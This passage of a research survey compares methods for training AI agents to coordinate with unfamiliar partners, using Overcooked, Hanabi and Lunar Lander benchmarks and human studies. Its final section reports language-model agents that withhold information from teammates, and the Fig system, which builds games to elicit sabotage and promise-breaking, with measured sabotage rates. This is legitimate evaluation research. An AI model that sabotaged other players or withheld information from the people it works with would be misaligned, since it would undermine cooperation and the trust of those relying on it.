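Most comparisons so far come from researchers who ran both their own method and its rivals, and who usually chose the test partners too. They may have tuned the methods unequally or chosen test partners that resemble one method's training partners. Benchmarks that treat several methods alike reduce these problems, and tests with people show whether success with artificial partners carries over to human ones.

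### Seven ways of making partners on one benchmark

*JaxAHT*, the library that comes with estimated best-response scores, compares seven methods on five tasks. BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi train partners to be incompatible with one another, and ROTATE trains them to expose the agent's current weaknesses. The other three, fictitious co-play, COLE and TrajeDi, never reward a partner for a low score. TrajeDi gives a population a bonus for playing varied games.

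The tasks were foraging on a small and a large grid, Cramped Room, Coordination Ring, and a Hanabi game with three colours and three ranks. Every method got the same number of game steps, and the developers tried up to 140 settings per method on each task. They chose the settings with one set of partners and tested with another, over five training runs. The test partners included hand-written programs, policies based on recorded human play, and partners made by self-play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi.

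No method was best on every task. ROTATE, CoMeDi and fictitious co-play were the strongest overall, each best on at least one task, and COLE was often the weakest. The developers chart the scores with 95% confidence intervals but don't print the values, so the gaps are hard to quantify. They found it surprising that fictitious co-play and TrajeDi were competitive, because the limits of these two methods had motivated the adversarial ones. They suspect that earlier studies compared methods under less equal conditions.

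This result supports adversarial partners less strongly than the ROTATE study did, where ROTATE beat fictitious co-play on all three tasks the two studies share. The results don't necessarily conflict, because fictitious co-play may have won on the large grid or in Hanabi, neither of which the ROTATE study included. The test pool could favour either CoMeDi or fictitious co-play, since it has CoMeDi partners like those CoMeDi trains with and self-play partners like those fictitious co-play trains with.

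The library comes from the University of Texas at Austin and Google. Its corresponding author, Caroline Wang, is also the first author of the ROTATE study, so this is not an independent test of ROTATE, although a mixed result from ROTATE's own developers is easier to believe than a clear win would have been. The benchmark leaves out LIPO, ADVERSITY, GOAT and rational policy gradient, as well as the full game of Hanabi, where training a single self-play agent typically takes about a billion steps.

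### Test partners that no method trained

Agents from the competing methods make awkward test partners for one another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that a method may then meet partners much like the ones it trained with, which makes the comparison unfair. They propose a way of making test partners that doesn't depend on any of the methods:

1. The program draws a random reward function. It consists of the game's own points plus bonuses or penalties for a few events, such as putting an onion in a pot.
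2. One player learns to maximise this reward while the other learns to maximise the ordinary score, so each new partner comes with an approximate best response.
3. After many such runs, the program selects the partners whose best responses differ most from one another.
4. It adds less trained versions of them, to cover different levels of skill.

The reward still includes the game's own points to keep the partners from sabotaging the game, and a limit on the number of bonuses rules out very odd behaviour. Step 3 has the same aim as BRDiv, but it only selects for different best responses and never rewards a partner for doing badly with anyone.

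Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that the benchmark's results in Overcooked agree with those of an experiment with people. The JaxAHT developers leave out the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination layouts because, they note, methods differed little on them in the benchmark. The test partners don't depend on the agent under test, so they are fair to every method, but they may not expose a weakness that only one agent has.

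### Why separately trained cooks fail together

All these benchmarks assume that a low score with a competent stranger reveals a problem of coordination. The researchers behind *OvercookedV2* tested this assumption in the five standard kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with one change to the starting positions:

1. The program pairs the ten agents in every combination and records their games.
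2. It saves every tenth state of these games.
3. Each agent trains by self-play, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. The program repeats this ten times during training.

Two different agents never train together, so they can't work out a shared convention. They only practise in situations that arise when strangers meet. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
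|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play agents already cooperate with agents from other runs in the first two kitchens. In the other three, the varied starts removed 87% of the gap between self-play and cross-play in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. The researchers conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar states, and that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

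The conclusion fits Forced Coordination best. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remains, worth more than three soups, and the researchers think this kitchen probably has two equally good strategies. The test was also lenient, because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents that later played each other. A partner from outside the group might lead an agent into states that nobody saved. The shared states could also have pushed all ten agents towards the same habits. For example, if most of the states showed both cooks moving clockwise, each agent would get more practice at going clockwise.

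### What "incompatible" should mean

The same researchers adapt the pet-guessing game from off-belief learning to show how unfamiliar states can look like clashing conventions. In their version, Alice presses one of several buttons to light a numbered bulb, and Bob works out whether the pet is a cat or a dog from whether the number is odd or even.

Each pair trained by self-play settles on one button, so its Bob never learns to read the other bulbs and does badly with a new Alice. By the usual measure, each Alice is incompatible with the other Bobs, because she scores well with her own Bob and badly with them. But a Bob who trains with an Alice pressing buttons at random learns to read every bulb and guesses correctly with all of these Alices.

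Two years before their work on rational policy gradient, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, worked out which facts about a partner matter. A driver needs to know which side of the road others use but doesn't need to know where they are going. They call two partners strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. In one of their examples, the agent chooses the row and the partner chooses the column:

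| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best response is A whether a partner plays C, plays E or switches between them, so these partners are equivalent. A search that finds one and then another has found nothing new. A partner who plays D more than half the time teaches the agent something, because the best response is then B.

This definition identifies partners that require the same responses, but partners that aren't equivalent can still be compatible. In the guessing game, a Bob who can read only the first Alice's bulbs is a best response to her but not to the second Alice, so the two Alices aren't equivalent, but a Bob who can read every bulb is a best response to both. Two partners conflict only if no policy is a best response to both, as with the robots that swerve left and right. Even then, the agent may lose little if the game is long enough for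 it to notice its partner's convention and copy it.

The counterclockwise cook that rational policy gradient found in Cramped Room is harder to classify. The self-play agent might have stepped aside if it had practised from positions where the two meet head-on. The failure is real either way, because the agent did badly with what seems to be a competent cook. But if the agent failed because its training didn't cover that position, adding partners with new conventions may not be the best remedy.

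The experiment with varied starting positions suggests a way to test whether an agent fails with a partner found by the search because of unfamiliar states or conflicting conventions. Researchers could record games between the two, then continue the agent's self-play training from those states without letting it play with that partner. If its score with the partner recovers, unfamiliar states caused most of the failure. If the score stays low, conflicting conventions are the more likely cause. CoMeDi's mixed-play already does something similar during training.

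### Kitchens where the recipe is a secret

The second half of the OvercookedV2 study introduces kitchens where familiarity with the states isn't enough. Players see only a small area around them, and only one of them can see the sign that shows which soup to cook. The other player has to learn the recipe somehow, and a wrong delivery can cost points. There are three types of kitchen:

- In the first type, a button reveals the recipe to both players for a small cost.
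- The second has no such button, but the players find out whether each delivery was correct.
- The third gives no feedback, so the informed cook has to show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

Each type comes in a simple and a more complex version. In the simple versions, ten agents per method gave these averages:

| Kitchen | Self-play agents with themselves | Self-play agents in cross-play | Varied starts in cross-play | Other-play in cross-play | Fictitious co-play in cross-play |
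|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Feedback on deliveries | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demonstration | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

The self-play agents invented codes, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter, and their partners from other runs repeatedly delivered the wrong soup. Varied starts helped a lot only in the demonstration kitchen. Scores vary widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of up to 124, so the smaller differences mean little.

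These kitchens are a better place than the standard ones to look for incompatible partners, because the codes are arbitrary, as in Hanabi. The study didn't test any adversarial method in them.

### Seventy-three people and six agents

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* includes one of the larger tests with people. Its method, CECP, first trains self-play partners in many randomly generated kitchens and saves each one at an early, middle and late stage. It then trains an agent with six of these partners, again in many kitchens, and has the agent predict the next state. CECP never rewards a partner for a low score.

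Each of the 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one game of 200 steps, half the usual length, with each of six agents in random order. Five of the agents came from fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE (which rewards an agent for identifying its partner) and CEC (self-play in many kitchens). Of these five, only CoMeDi used adversarial training partners.

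CECP's agent scored significantly higher than every rival across the two kitchens, though it had never trained in either and most of its rivals had trained specifically for them. Participants also found it more adaptive and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The scores with human partners appear only in a chart, without exact figures, and each method played only about 36 games per kitchen.

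The study also measures how differently the partners in each population act in the same state, on a scale where 0 means that they all act alike. Averaged over the five standard kitchens, the figures were:

| Population | Difference in actions |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 0.43 |
| MEP | 0.34 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.31 |
| CECP | 0.30 |

CoMeDi's partners were the most varied, but CECP's agent, which trained with the least varied population, did best with people. This doesn't show that adversarial partners are useless, because CECP's agent also had many more kitchens to practise in, memory, the extra prediction task and three billion steps of training. A fair test would include an agent trained with CoMeDi's partners in the same varied kitchens, which the study doesn't have.

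A foraging game in the same study shows that varied surroundings can't always replace varied partners. Two agents had to stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many different places coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, they scored about half as much as CECP. Like the swerving robots, the agents had to choose between two equally good options, and an agent can't learn which goal a stranger will pick by training on more grids.

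With human partners, CoMeDi clearly beat self-play in its developers' study, roughly tied with LIPO in the world-model study, and did worse than GOAT in the harder of the two kitchens used to test GOAT. The studies that introduced ADVERSITY, ROTATE and rational policy gradient tested their agents with artificial partners instead, some trained on human games.

### How closely generated partners resemble people

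A partner search would be more convincing if someone measured how human-like its partners are. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured this for partners with built-in human limits. In their version of Lunar Lander, one player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters. The partners react with a delay, miss small changes in speed and angle, and hold each key for at least 80 milliseconds. These partners train for the ordinary score.

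Twenty people played ten games alone, with both controls, and so did 45 limited agents and 45 ordinary ones. The researchers described each player's games by 22 features, such as how long they held each key, and compared the groups by a measure called energy distance:

distance(X, Y) = 2 · E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The first term is twice the average difference between a player from one group and a player from the other. The other two subtract the average differences within each group, so that a varied group doesn't look distant just because it is varied. Identical groups have a distance of 0. Here are that distance and four of the features:

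| | People | Limited agents | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people | 1.19 | 4.12 | 7.41 |
| Average press of the main engine | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time taken to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time pressing nothing | 45% | 31% | 45% |

The 1.19 is the average distance between two random halves of the human group. The limited agents were closer to people than the ordinary agents were, but still about three and a half times as far from people as the two human halves were from each other. They also matched people less well than the ordinary agents did on five features, including the last two in the table. With only 20 people, the ranking of the two kinds of agent is more certain than the distances.

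When tested with the same unfamiliar partners in this experiment, the agent trained with limited, more human-like partners scored about the same as agents trained by fictitious co-play and by a population-based method. All the test partners were artificial. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people, which should show whether rankings from artificial partners also hold with people.

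The researchers didn't measure any adversarially found partners, but the same approach could work for them. One could record people in Cramped Room and check whether the counterclockwise cook plays more like them than the cook who stands in front of the plates. The comparison would have to use games played in pairs. A partner that sabotages only strangers behaves normally alone or with its own kind, so a comparison of solo games would not distinguish it from a person.

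### Tests that put language models among other players

Language models that work together can fail even without a difficult partner. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that others held, and sending it carried no penalty. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result, while others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. An agent like this would have high regret with almost any partner, so searching for its worst partner would reveal little that ordinary tests don't.

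*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) comes closer to partner search. Its system creates situations in which a model may show a given behaviour. A user describes the behaviour, such as sabotage. Language models then choose from 135 text games or invent new ones, and change the rules, the tested model's instructions or the other players. For instance, one type of opponent trusts any promise, which gives the tested model a chance to break one.

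Gu and colleagues tested five models, which they told to play to win. Here, sabotage means that the tested model harms another player's chances, whereas in Overcooked the suspected saboteur is the partner.

| Behaviour | Games with an attempt | Increase over the unmodified game, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 43.1% | 16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
| Cooperation | 79.6% | 14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |

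The increases come from the 10 sabotage scenarios and 16 cooperation scenarios that have a comparable unmodified game. Both increases are uncertain, and the one for cooperation could be zero.

Fig designs opponents as well as games, but it doesn't search for opponents the way ROTATE and ADVERSITY do. It fixes each opponent before the tested model plays, and doesn't adjust the opponent to make the model do worse. Gu and colleagues leave adaptive groups of opponents to future work. They also put little emphasis on purely cooperative games, where a partner found by search could simply sabotage the score.

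Human reviewers checked whether the opponents were believable. They judged only 13 of 30 games realistic when fixed code controlled the opponent, but 29 of 30 when the code made only the moves needed for the test and a language model handled the rest.
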